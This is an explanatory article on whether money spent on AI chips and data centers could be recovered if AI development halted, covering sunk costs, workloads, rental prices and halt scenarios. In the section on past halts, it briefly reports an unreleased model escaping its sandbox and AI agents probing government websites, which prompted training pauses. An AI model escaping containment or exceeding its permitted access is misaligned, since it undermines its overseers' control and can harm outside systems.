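# Are AI compute investments sunk or redeployable?

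## What does it mean for AI compute to be sunk or redeployable?

AI companies train and run their models on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Training produces or improves a model, and inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Both happen in data centers, which may have hundreds of thousands of chips at one site, and people in the field call all of this capacity "compute". Compute is very expensive. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The projection for 2026 is above $800 billion, which would exceed the cash from the five companies' operations for the first time.

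A company or government might conclude that one line of AI work is too dangerous to continue. Whether the money already invested would be an obstacle to stopping depends partly on how much of it the owners could recover by using the equipment for other work. Optimism about this was common in 2025. Axios' *What AI's spending boom is really buying* described the spending as a hedge, because a company that builds a giant data center for AI "still has a giant data center" if AI disappoints. GPUs had already been repurposed twice, from rendering video games to mining bitcoin and then to training AI. Van Nieuwerburgh is warier and lists "uncertain residual values" among the risks that data center investors now carry. Neither was discussing a halt for safety reasons, but their disagreement applies almost equally to one.

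### Sunk cost, redeployment value and asset specificity

A sunk cost is the part of past spending that the owner cannot recover by selling the asset or using it for something else. Redeployment value is what the asset is worth in its best alternative use, minus the cost of converting it. The sunk cost is the purchase price minus the redeployment value. How much of a chip's price is sunk therefore depends on what other people would pay for it, not on the chip alone, and can change suddenly.

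Asset specificity is the degree to which an asset loses value when it moves to another use or user. The term comes from the economist Oliver Williamson, who identified several sources of it. An asset may be fixed in one place, like a data center beside a particular substation, or designed for one task, like a chip that a company develops for its own software. A supplier may also have added capacity that it would not have built without one large customer. Skills can be specific too, since an engineer whose expertise is in one company's training system is worth less elsewhere. Williamson was mainly interested in how specificity affects bargaining. Once a supplier has spent money on something only one customer can use, that customer can demand a lower price, so suppliers of specific assets tend to ask for long, binding contracts before they build.

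A sunk cost should not affect a rational decision. Let K be what the owner has already spent, V what continuing is worth from today onward (after all further costs), and R the redeployment value. An owner who continues ends up with V − K, and one who stops ends up with R − K. K appears in both expressions and cancels, so the owner should continue if V is greater than R and stop if it is smaller. A manager who continues because K is large commits the sunk-cost fallacy. Researchers who study organizations call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing or dangerous course because of what they have already put in.

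R does not cancel, which is why redeployability matters. A railway tunnel has no second use, so its owner gives up nothing by continuing to run trains through it. The owner will keep doing so as long as fares cover the running costs, and this is rational even if the original investment was foolish. But if a neighbor would rent a delivery van for $100 a day, the van's owner loses $100 in rent every day it stays on a bad route. Economists call that forgone rent an opportunity cost. The easier an asset is to move, the more its owner gives up by leaving it where it is.

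Two firms that continue a dubious project can therefore look the same from outside even though their reasons differ. One may be escalating, while the other may have hardware that is good for nothing else. Both are cases of lock-in, in which past investment or commitments make a firm continue when it would otherwise stop, but they call for different remedies. Clearer thinking or a new chief executive may get the escalating firm to stop. The firm with the specialized hardware is already thinking clearly, and it will stop only if its alternatives become more valuable or continuing becomes more expensive.

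### Money spent and money still owed

K covers only money already spent, but AI companies have also promised large payments that they have not yet made. Whether a promised payment counts against continuing depends on whether stopping would cancel it. If a firm can call off next year's chip order at no charge, the full price of that order counts against continuing, because stopping saves it. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer must pay for the capacity made available to it, even if it doesn't use that capacity. Stopping saves none of that money, so the obligation drops out of the comparison just as K does, even though the payment lies in the future.

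Suppose a firm owes $2 billion over the next two years for data center capacity and can sublet that capacity for $1.5 billion. If the firm stops using the capacity, it recovers $1.5 billion and loses $0.5 billion. If the contract forbids subletting, it loses the full $2 billion. The same chips in the same building can therefore have very different redeployment values for the customer, depending on whether the contract allows subletting.

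Money still owed can also bankrupt a firm that stops using its compute. An owner who paid cash for a cluster can switch it off and is only poorer, but a tenant who does so still needs revenue to pay the next invoice. More of the industry is taking on such obligations. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that as spending outgrows cash flow, the big buyers are turning to leases, joint ventures, project debt and special-purpose companies, which among other things make their contingent obligations harder to see. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis of the build-out, add that customers sign take-or-pay contracts while it is still uncertain when the capacity will be ready.

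### What the money buys

"Compute" covers assets with very different lifespans. Lee and Greenbaum put the life of an accelerator at four to six years, a range companies also commonly use in their accounts. The figure is about 20 years for data center buildings and often 25 or more for power infrastructure.

Their assumptions about unit costs also allow a rough estimate of each layer's share of the total. They assume that one of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, with its portion of the server, costs $80,500 and draws 3 kilowatts, plus a fifth more for cooling and other overheads. They put data center construction at $15 million per megawatt and new power supply at $2,500 per kilowatt. A site that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would then hold about 278,000 accelerators. The chips and servers would cost $22.4 billion, the data center $15 billion and the power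 supply $2.5 billion, or about $40 billion in total.

| Layer | Usual lifetime | Share of the cost of a new site |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their servers | 4–6 years | about 56% |
| Networking equipment | about as long as the servers | no separate figure |
| Buildings, with cooling and power distribution | about 20 years | about 38% |
| Power supply, from the grid or on-site plants | 25 years or more | about 6% |
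| Power contracts | often 10–20 years | none (a running cost, owed over time) |

The split is approximate. It applies the $15 million to all the power the site draws; if the figure covers only the power that reaches the chips, their share rises to 60 percent. Other estimates are similar. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates $41 billion per gigawatt, with about two-thirds going to IT equipment and one-third to real estate and its power infrastructure. The research firm Bernstein's October figures, which appear in 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), range from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion depending on the chip. Nvidia's Rubin is the most expensive, and a chip that OpenAI designed for itself is among the cheaper ones. Because the range is only about an eighth of the top figure, a company that chooses custom chips saves a modest part of the site's cost, and it ends up with hardware that fewer outsiders know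 how to use.

Lee and Greenbaum model total AI investment of $765 billion for 2026. (The five companies' $800 billion also includes their non-AI spending and leaves out all other buyers.) If chips and other IT equipment account for 56 to 67 percent of the total, roughly $430 billion to $510 billion of that year's investment goes into the layer that wears out first.

Most of the value at stake in a halt declines quickly, so redeployment has to happen soon to be worth much. An owner who idles a cluster for two years while regulators deliberate loses a third to a half of its working life. This decline also makes a halt easier over time, because a firm that stops buying new chips will have little left to lose on its old ones after four or five years. Land, buildings and electricity supply hold their value much longer, but Lee and Greenbaum report that developers already find some data centers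 designed less than two years ago short of power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

### Three kinds of halt

How much value a halt would destroy depends on who stops and what they stop doing. In a single-firm halt, one company stops a line of AI development while others continue. Its rivals still want accelerators, and as of November 2026 demand for them exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). In a training halt, all companies stop training more capable models but keep running existing ones. They no longer need chips for that training, but they still need many for inference. In a general halt, all companies stop both training and most use of advanced AI models, and the hardware must be used outside advanced AI or sit idle.

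Individual companies have already halted training in mild form. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September because its agents had been probing government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company kept selling its existing models and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment, the work of making models behave as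 intended.

Both companies described the effects of these pauses in terms of competition. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced his remarks on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The focus on competition makes economic sense, because a firm with customers to serve and safety research to run need not leave many chips idle during a pause of a few weeks. These episodes therefore provide little evidence about how hardware would weigh on a longer pause.

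The proposals that would bind every company would also start with measures gentler than a training halt. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the rate at which models improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build still better ones. The government could also block a particular release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk, in effect ordering a single company to halt. Amodei rejects a wider pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that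 nobody could build AI safely.

A waiting period barely reduces the value of the equipment, because the chips stay in use throughout. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months. The delay is no longer than that because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

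In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took a different approach. They want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that adequate safeguards are in place. If every lab reached a limit and none could show this, training would effectively halt, while existing models would keep running. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the statement names no first limit and no one to check compliance, so it is unclear how soon the limits would constrain the labs.

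Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If China refuses, development would resume slowly. He seems to find milder steps inadequate because, in his modeling, Anthropic's six-week delay, with other research continuing, pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days. None of these proposals includes a general halt, but it is a useful limiting case because it would leave the hardware with the fewest alternative uses.

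### A $12 billion cluster

An invented example puts the pieces together. A company paid $12 billion two years ago for a cluster of accelerators and the site that houses it, which at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt would be a campus of nearly 300 megawatts. It has no debt. It is using the cluster for a project that now looks risky. From here on the project will turn out to be worth either $12 billion or $1 billion, at even odds, so continuing is worth $6.5 billion on average. If this company alone stops, the cluster is worth $7 billion in its best other use. If all companies stop, everyone is looking for other uses at once, and the figure falls to $3 billion. (A training halt and a general halt would not really give the same number; how far apart they lie depends on what the chips would rent for in each.)

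| | One firm stops | All firms stop |
|---|---|---|
| Redeployment value | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Sunk part of the $12 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| Average value of continuing | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Gain or loss to the owner from stopping | gain of $0.5 billion | loss of $3.5 billion |
| Choice of an owner who ignores harm to others | stop | continue |

The original $12 billion does not affect whether the owner should stop. If the cluster had cost $20 billion, the sunk part would be $13 billion in the first case and $17 billion in the second, but the owner should still stop in the first and continue in the second. The sunk part is also not the cost of stopping. In the single-firm halt, $5 billion is lost whatever the owner does next, and stopping leaves the company half a billion dollars better off than continuing.

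The margin is only half a billion dollars, so slightly better odds for the project would reverse the decision. The more specific the assets, the less the owner gives up by continuing, and the lower the chance of success needed to justify it. With $7 billion on offer elsewhere, that chance must be above about 55 percent (6 in 11). With $3 billion on offer, about 18 percent (2 in 11) is enough. If the cluster had no other use, the owner would continue even with no hope of success, because the bad outcome still brings in $1 billion and stopping brings in nothing.

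These figures leave out harm to others. Suppose that continuing also imposes expected damage of $5 billion on the public. Continuing is then worth only $1.5 billion to society as a whole, so redeployment is better in both columns, but the owner still prefers to continue when all firms stop. Changing that preference would take a penalty for continuing, or a payment for stopping, of more than $3.5 billion. The required amount is probably higher, because the example values the project at $6.5 billion in both cases, whereas a company that continued after all its rivals had stopped would have the market to itself.

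## Which other work can AI accelerators do?

In the invented example, the cluster was worth $7 billion elsewhere if one firm stopped and $3 billion if all did. Such values depend on what other work the chips can do. They would most likely be reused for other AI work, because accelerators that train a model can usually also serve one to customers. They have far fewer uses outside AI, and recent chip designs have narrowed those further.

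### What each kind of work needs

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. A chip runs the model by multiplying these parameters by numbers that represent the text. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. The hardware's performance depends on how fast it multiplies, how much its memory holds, how quickly the memory delivers its contents (the bandwidth), how quickly chips exchange data, and which number formats they handle well. An 8-bit number takes an eighth of the space of a 64-bit number and needs far less circuitry to multiply, but it is precise to only a digit or two.

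In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters after every batch. This takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for running the model. Training also takes much more memory. The usual method stores a record of recent adjustments beside each parameter, which brings the total to around 16 bytes per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes, or the memory of 200 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. The finished model, stored in 8-bit numbers, fits on 13 chips. In practice, training runs use tens of thousands of chips to finish within months. Each chip works on its own share of the text, and all of them must combine their adjustments after every step before any can continue, which is why training clusters have such expensive networks.

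During inference, a chip first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must fetch all the parameters involved from memory. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes, so it can perform roughly 590 operations for each byte it reads. Writing for a single user needs only two operations per byte, which would leave more than 99 percent of the arithmetic capacity unused, so operators answer some 300 requests together and share each fetch among them. Each open request also needs memory to store its conversation so far. This helps explain why memory has grown to 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

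Reinforcement learning falls between training and inference. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to favor what scored well. Much of the computing goes into the attempts. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called reinforcement learning "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function" in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a small, specialized set of examples. It resembles pre-training on a much smaller scale, and one server may be enough because operators often adjust only a small set of added parameters.

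| Workload | What usually runs short | Traffic between servers | Common number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Arithmetic | Heavy and constant | 16-bit, 8-bit |
| Reinforcement learning | Memory bandwidth for attempts, arithmetic for updates | Moderate | 16-bit, 8-bit |
| Inference | Memory size and bandwidth | Light, except for very large models | 8-bit, 4-bit |
| Fine-tuning | Memory size | Light to moderate | 16-bit, sometimes lower |
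| Classical simulation | 64-bit arithmetic or memory bandwidth | Often heavy | 64-bit, sometimes 32-bit |

### Turning a training cluster into inference servers

Suppose an operator has 24,000 H100s in 3,000 servers of eight chips each, and wants to use them to serve the trillion-parameter model. Most of the conversion is software:

1. The operator saves the state of the training run and stops it. The run can resume from that point later.
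2. Engineers convert the finished model to 8-bit or 4-bit numbers and check that its answers have not become noticeably worse.
3. They divide the cluster into groups, each big enough to hold one copy of the model. At 8 bits, a copy takes two servers, whose 1.28 terabytes of memory leave 280 gigabytes for users' conversations. The cluster becomes 1,500 groups.
4. Within a group, they split the model's arithmetic among the chips, relying on the very fast links inside each server. They can also put different layers of the model on different servers, but Epoch AI found that in practice the only reason to prefer this over running more copies is to fit a large model into memory.
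5. They add a router that sends each request to a group with room for it, along with the storage, ordinary processors and internet connections that a customer service needs.

The 1,500 groups exchange almost no data with one another, so most of the network that combined adjustments during training goes unused. Networking commonly makes up about a tenth to a fifth of a large cluster's hardware cost. For the one-gigawatt site described earlier, that would be roughly $2.5 billion to $5.6 billion on top of the $22.4 billion for chips and servers. Some of the network is still useful for inference, because operators often read prompts on one set of servers and write answers on another, which means moving conversations between them, and they spread the largest models over many servers. But someone who wants only inference could build a cluster with a lower-capacity network, and won't pay extra for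 the additional capacity.

A chip may also be poorly suited to its new work. One bought for its arithmetic may spend most of its time waiting for memory. In one comparison by the price-data seller Ornn, a chip from 2020 served a particular open model more cheaply than the newer H100, but this is weak evidence about the two chips because Ornn drew on tests with different setups. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* also argues that long-running agents, batch evaluation and reinforcement learning tolerate delays and can run on whatever hardware is cheapest. That argument is sounder, and it matters for remote training sites because a customer whose task takes several minutes will not notice a few extra milliseconds of travel time.

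Anthropic already moves its compute around in this way. Rao said the company uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs interchangeably to develop models, run them for its own staff and serve customers, and can change the allocation at fairly short notice. He said it could earn billions of dollars by selling customers the compute that its employees use. But he also said Anthropic will not reduce the compute for model development below a certain minimum, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. At Anthropic, at least, chips stay on model development because management chooses to keep them there.

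### How much inference would have to grow

A training halt would free the chips that labs use for research and training, but customers might not want enough extra inference to fill them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. Anthropic devoted a larger share to research and training, spending $4.1 billion on them and $2.7 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI used.

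OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total compute commitment for the year at about $50 billion. These figures come from different reports, so they give only a rough estimate of training's share. If research and training take a share t of the compute, inference must grow to 1/(1 − t) times its present size to use all of it.

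| | Research and training | Inference | Inference needed to fill the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | 2 times the present level |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 plan | about 64% | about 36% | 2.8 times |

The amount of training compute that a halt would free depends on its rules. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small part of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments. A rule that banned only the large final runs would therefore leave most of these chips in their current use.

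Growth of 2 to 2.8 times is modest by the industry's recent standards. OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, and at that pace the gap would close in six to nine months. But costs rose partly because OpenAI paid more for capacity at short notice, so its revenue forecast may be a safer guide. OpenAI expects revenue to rise from $13.1 billion in 2025 to $30 billion in 2026, and at that pace the gap would close in 10 to 15 months.

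Both estimates assume that no new chips arrive, but the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If each lab's fleet kept growing at that rate, inference would need 19 to 28 months to catch up even if it quadrupled every year, and it would never catch up if it grew at the pace of OpenAI's revenue forecast. More efficient software would widen the gap, because each chip would produce more tokens. So if training halted, the labs would also have to cut their chip orders to avoid leaving many chips idle for long.

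The amounts look smaller against the whole world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest American labs together probably used less than half. If all five divide it as OpenAI and Anthropic did, their research and training takes up at most 25 to 30 percent of the total. All other uses would then have to grow by about a third to two-fifths to absorb it. (This leaves out training at smaller and foreign labs, which a halt would also stop, and the big labs' share has probably risen since.)

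A halt by a single firm would affect little of the world's AI computing capacity. Half of OpenAI's fleet came to about 870,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts chips by their 8-bit speed relative to an H100. That is 5 to 7.5 percent of world capacity, and the industry adds that much in three or four weeks.

Demand in 2026 would probably have put those chips to use quickly. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, Anthropic's profit margin fell in the third quarter mainly because it had taken on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. A company taking on compute at those prices would clearly have a use for idle training chips.

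My doubt about extrapolating from this would be the same as any salesperson's: customers have been buying more partly because the product keeps improving.

Rao thinks the returns to having the most capable model are extremely high, especially among business customers. If he is right, a halt to training at all labs would slow the growth in inference that is expected to absorb the freed chips, because no lab would have a better model to offer. A halt at a single firm would not have this effect, since its rivals would keep releasing new models.

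### Work outside language models

In a general halt, only work outside advanced AI would remain for accelerators. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia alone had sold 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the size of that remaining work can be compared with this figure.

Recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see, are probably the largest of these uses. They already run on accelerators at companies like Meta and Google. They store very long tables of users and items, so they often need memory and fast links more than arithmetic. Epoch AI leaves this work out of its estimates for the two companies' AI labs, and there is no separate public figure for it. It is part of the half or more of world AI compute that the five big labs do not use, which also serves cloud customers, smaller labs and video generation.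 It could presumably continue during a general halt. But Meta and Google can already give their recommendation systems as many chips as they think worthwhile, and they would want several times more only if the cost of compute fell steeply.

Classical simulation is tiny by comparison. Microsoft's Eagle, a system with 14,400 H100s, ranked fifth in the world on the Top500 list of supercomputers (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025, *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*). In mid-2025, the combined speed of all 500 machines on the list was about 25 times Eagle's. Roughly 360,000 H100s could match that, less than 3 percent of what Nvidia had sold. The list includes most of the world's big public machines for climate research, physics and nuclear weapons work.

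Weather forecasting needs only a small part of the computing capacity built for AI. The two main forecasting computers of the US National Weather Service have a combined speed of 29 petaflops, about the same as 750 H100s. Forecasters would use more computing power if they had it, but AI is reducing how much they need. GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU.

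Molecular simulation tracks how atoms move in proteins and other materials, and it runs well on GPUs. The largest effort by number of participants was probably Folding@home, which runs on volunteers' home computers. At its peak in 2020 it reached about 2.4 exaflops, equivalent on paper to about 36,000 H100s, or 0.3 percent of the yardstick. Drug discovery combines such simulations with AI models that predict how molecules fit together. In late 2025 the drugmaker Eli Lilly announced what it described as the most powerful system owned by any pharmaceutical company, with just over 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips, or about 0.02 percent of the yardstick. Cheaper chips would help researchers screen more molecules, but researchers would still need years to make the promising ones and test them in laboratories and clinics.

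Data center chips have become less suited to rendering images for films and games. The H100 lacks the circuits that Nvidia's graphics cards use to trace rays of light, and studios do much of their final rendering on ordinary processors. Even one of the heaviest film jobs on record, the second *Avatar*, took around 3.3 billion processor-hours, which a few thousand servers could supply in a year. Cryptocurrency mining no longer offers much work either, since Ethereum, the main currency that people mined with GPUs, ended mining in 2022.

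### Why newer chips suit simulation less well

A simulation advances in small steps, often millions of them, each starting from the result of the last. Rounding errors can accumulate and spoil the answer, so scientists traditionally use 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 digits. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers because their outputs depend on many parameters and training can compensate for small errors. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so one 64-bit multiplier takes up as much room as dozens of 8-bit ones. A designer who wants a faster AI chip therefore has a good reason to leave out 64-bit multipliers.

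Nvidia has already reduced much of the 64-bit speed of its AI chips. The H100 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, its successor the B200 about 40 trillion, and the B300 just over one trillion. A site with 100,000 B300s would be slower at 64-bit work than Eagle, which has 14,400 H100s. Nvidia's Rubin chips restore some of the lost speed, and the company also offers software that emulates 64-bit matrix arithmetic by combining many low-precision operations.

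Some users lose less than these figures suggest. The European weather center moved its main forecasts to 32-bit numbers in 2021, and most molecular simulation runs largely in 32-bit. Quantum chemistry and some kinds of fluid dynamics are harder to adapt. Still, even perfect 64-bit chips would leave the AI fleet with little work in a general halt, because all of the Top500's work would occupy less than 3 percent of the hardware.

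### Does specialized hardware reduce redeployability?

GPUs are the most general accelerators. Nvidia's programming software lets them run almost any parallel calculation, and thousands of companies employ people who know how to use it. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are more specialized for neural networks. Both can train and serve models, but much less scientific software exists for them. TPUs are easy to move between training and serving because of how they connect. According to Converge Digest, software-controlled optical switches join groups of 64 chips into pods of up to 9,216. An operator can split a pod into smaller units without rewiring it.

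Inference-only chips are narrower still. The start-up Groq, for example, designed a chip that generates answers very quickly because it keeps parameters in on-chip memory. But each chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so the trillion-parameter model would need more than 4,000 of them at 8 bits per parameter. Specializing too early is also risky. Microsoft designed its Maia 100 before the boom in generative AI, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the chip had too little memory bandwidth for inference and was never used in production.

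A chip can also be specific to its user. Amazon had deployed about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have been using about 58 percent of that capacity at the end of 2025. Another lab could not simply take over Anthropic's share. Rao said that Anthropic had to write its own compilers, the programs that translate a model into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic's share prospectus describes a software layer that assigns work among Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, and says this took "years of significant investment" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A lab that has used only GPUs would have to do much of this work before it could use Trainium efficiently.

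Whether the trend toward specialized hardware makes compute harder to redeploy therefore depends on the halt:

- In a single-firm halt, the main difficulty is finding another user who can run the chips. This is easy with GPUs and slower with Trainium. The halting firm can still use them for its own inference, and Anthropic says its Trainium agreement includes an expansion of inference in Asia and Europe.
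- In a training halt, chips that only do inference carry on as before. Chips that do both move over to inference, and their lack of 64-bit arithmetic is irrelevant.
- In a general halt, TPUs, Trainium and inference-only chips lose nearly all their uses except recommendation and other permitted AI. GPUs have more options, but those options are too small to employ more than a few percent of them.

Specialization therefore makes chips hardest to redeploy when a single firm stops using them and few others can program them. Even then, the problem may be temporary. Google has a substantial business supplying TPUs to outside customers, and each new customer who learns to use them makes the existing chips easier to pass on. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

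### Microsoft's "fungible" fleet

Microsoft calls its computing fleet "fungible", meaning that it can shift capacity between training and inference, between customers and between regions as demand changes. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, see some merit in this strategy. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, has more than 400 data centers in 70 regions. Large companies often have to keep their data in a particular country, and they may want AI to run beside their existing databases. A provider with many such customers does not depend on any one AI lab, and it can keep older GPUs in service if they help to sell other products.

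Most of the evidence against the claim comes from the same analysts. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, where one building holds more than 150,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, is entirely for OpenAI, and so is its sister site in Georgia. The typical customer for rented GPUs wanted 64 to 8,000 of them in standard eight-chip servers, but Microsoft had invested heavily in AMD chips and in racks that link 72 Nvidia chips, mainly for OpenAI. Its software for managing smaller clusters was also so poor that many AI start-ups went elsewhere. The analysts cite ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which trains video models in Arizona, as evidence that customers will use distant capacity, but they concede that it did so on a competitor's machines.

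Their analysis dates from November 2025, and the market has been changing. They had already met start-ups that rented 256 H100s in March 2025 and by November were looking for 9,000 chips in 72-chip racks. As more customers want these large systems, Microsoft's existing sites become easier to re-let.

Keeping a fleet flexible also costs money. Microsoft paused more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that it would otherwise have built by 2028, partly because OpenAI would have come to provide nearly half of Azure's revenue. Oracle became OpenAI's main supplier instead, with contracts that the analysts expect to yield about $150 billion in gross profit. They attribute the change to slow construction as well as caution, so flexibility accounts for only part of that sum. Still, the potential profit may help explain why other suppliers have been willing to build for a single customer.

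If OpenAI alone halted training, the Wisconsin site could switch from training OpenAI's models to serving them, and the fleet would look as fungible as Microsoft says it is. If OpenAI did not need the extra inference, Microsoft would have to lease the site to other customers. Another large lab could probably take the whole site, but dividing it among a hundred smaller tenants would require management software that Azure lacked in 2025.

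## How much would the chips be worth if one owner stopped, and if all did?

Redeploying the chips requires both suitable work and someone willing to pay for them. Nvidia's chips have a busy rental market, where sellers quote prices in dollars per GPU-hour. Those prices show roughly what a lab could earn today by renting out its cluster if it alone gave up a line of work. They are a poor guide to what the chips would earn if every lab stopped, because many of the customers now paying those prices would have to stop too.

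### What accelerators rent for

Most of the price data covers four Nvidia chips: the A100 (released in 2020), the H100 (2022), the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) and the B200 (from the next generation, Blackwell). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history up to the spring of 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports Ornn's prices for September, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) has readings for late November.

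| Chip | SemiAnalysis, March–April | Ornn, September 7 | EconoTimes, November 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.80 | $3.28 | $2.95 |
| H200 | – | $4.56 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $3.68 | $6.75 | $9.52 |

For the A100, Ornn reports a 20 percent rise in rent between March and September.

The columns come from different sources, and EconoTimes does not name its index, so the table does not reliably show changes over time. In mid-April Ornn listed the B200 at $4.95, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, about a third more than SemiAnalysis did that month. The gap between indices had widened by November. The $9.52 in the table is nearly double Ornn's April figure, but the data company Silicon Data found that B200 spot rents had risen only 28 percent since May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

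Much of the disagreement comes from how the companies build their indices. Ornn uses completed rentals, according to *Investing in Ornn* by a16z crypto, one of its investors. SemiAnalysis combines prices from the largest cloud companies, marketplaces and neoclouds (companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators). It gives the largest clouds the most weight, rejects sudden jumps, and includes survey answers for the H100. Such an index will lag when prices double in six weeks, as Ornn's B200 price did in the spring. Advertised prices are also higher than the prices people pay. In mid-October, one index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

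Contract length matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that AI sites earn about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, but $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. A firm that wants to leave a line of work permanently should value its cluster at roughly the five-year price, which is a quarter to a half of the short-term price.

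The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, yet the table shows it renting for 39 percent more in September and more than twice as much in late November. Inference is usually limited by memory, so customers may be paying extra for chips that suit it. If so, a training cluster built from such chips would be worth more when redeployed to inference than one built from H100s.

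Prices for the chips themselves are scarcer. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* puts the median asking price of a refurbished server with eight H100s at $246,000, or $30,750 per chip. That is 76 percent of the price of a new one, which is high for a design from 2022, though sellers may get less than they ask. The market is also young. The marketplace Compute Exchange began dealing in used H100s and A100s only in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), and its requests have ranged from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands.

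### Do old chips hold their value?

Ornn's September study makes the most detailed case that they do. Between March 1 and September 1, occupancy of the A100s it tracks rose from 74 to 90 percent, even though the capacity on offer grew by 13 percent. Customers were therefore renting about 37 percent more A100 capacity than six months before, and at higher prices, although the design was six years old.

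Ornn also estimated rents for the chips under contracts of different lengths. A contract's price averages the rent over its whole term, so comparing the three-year and five-year prices gives an implied rent for the fourth and fifth years.

| Chip | Five-year rate, as a share of the one-month rate | Implied rate in years four and five |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 60% | 47% |
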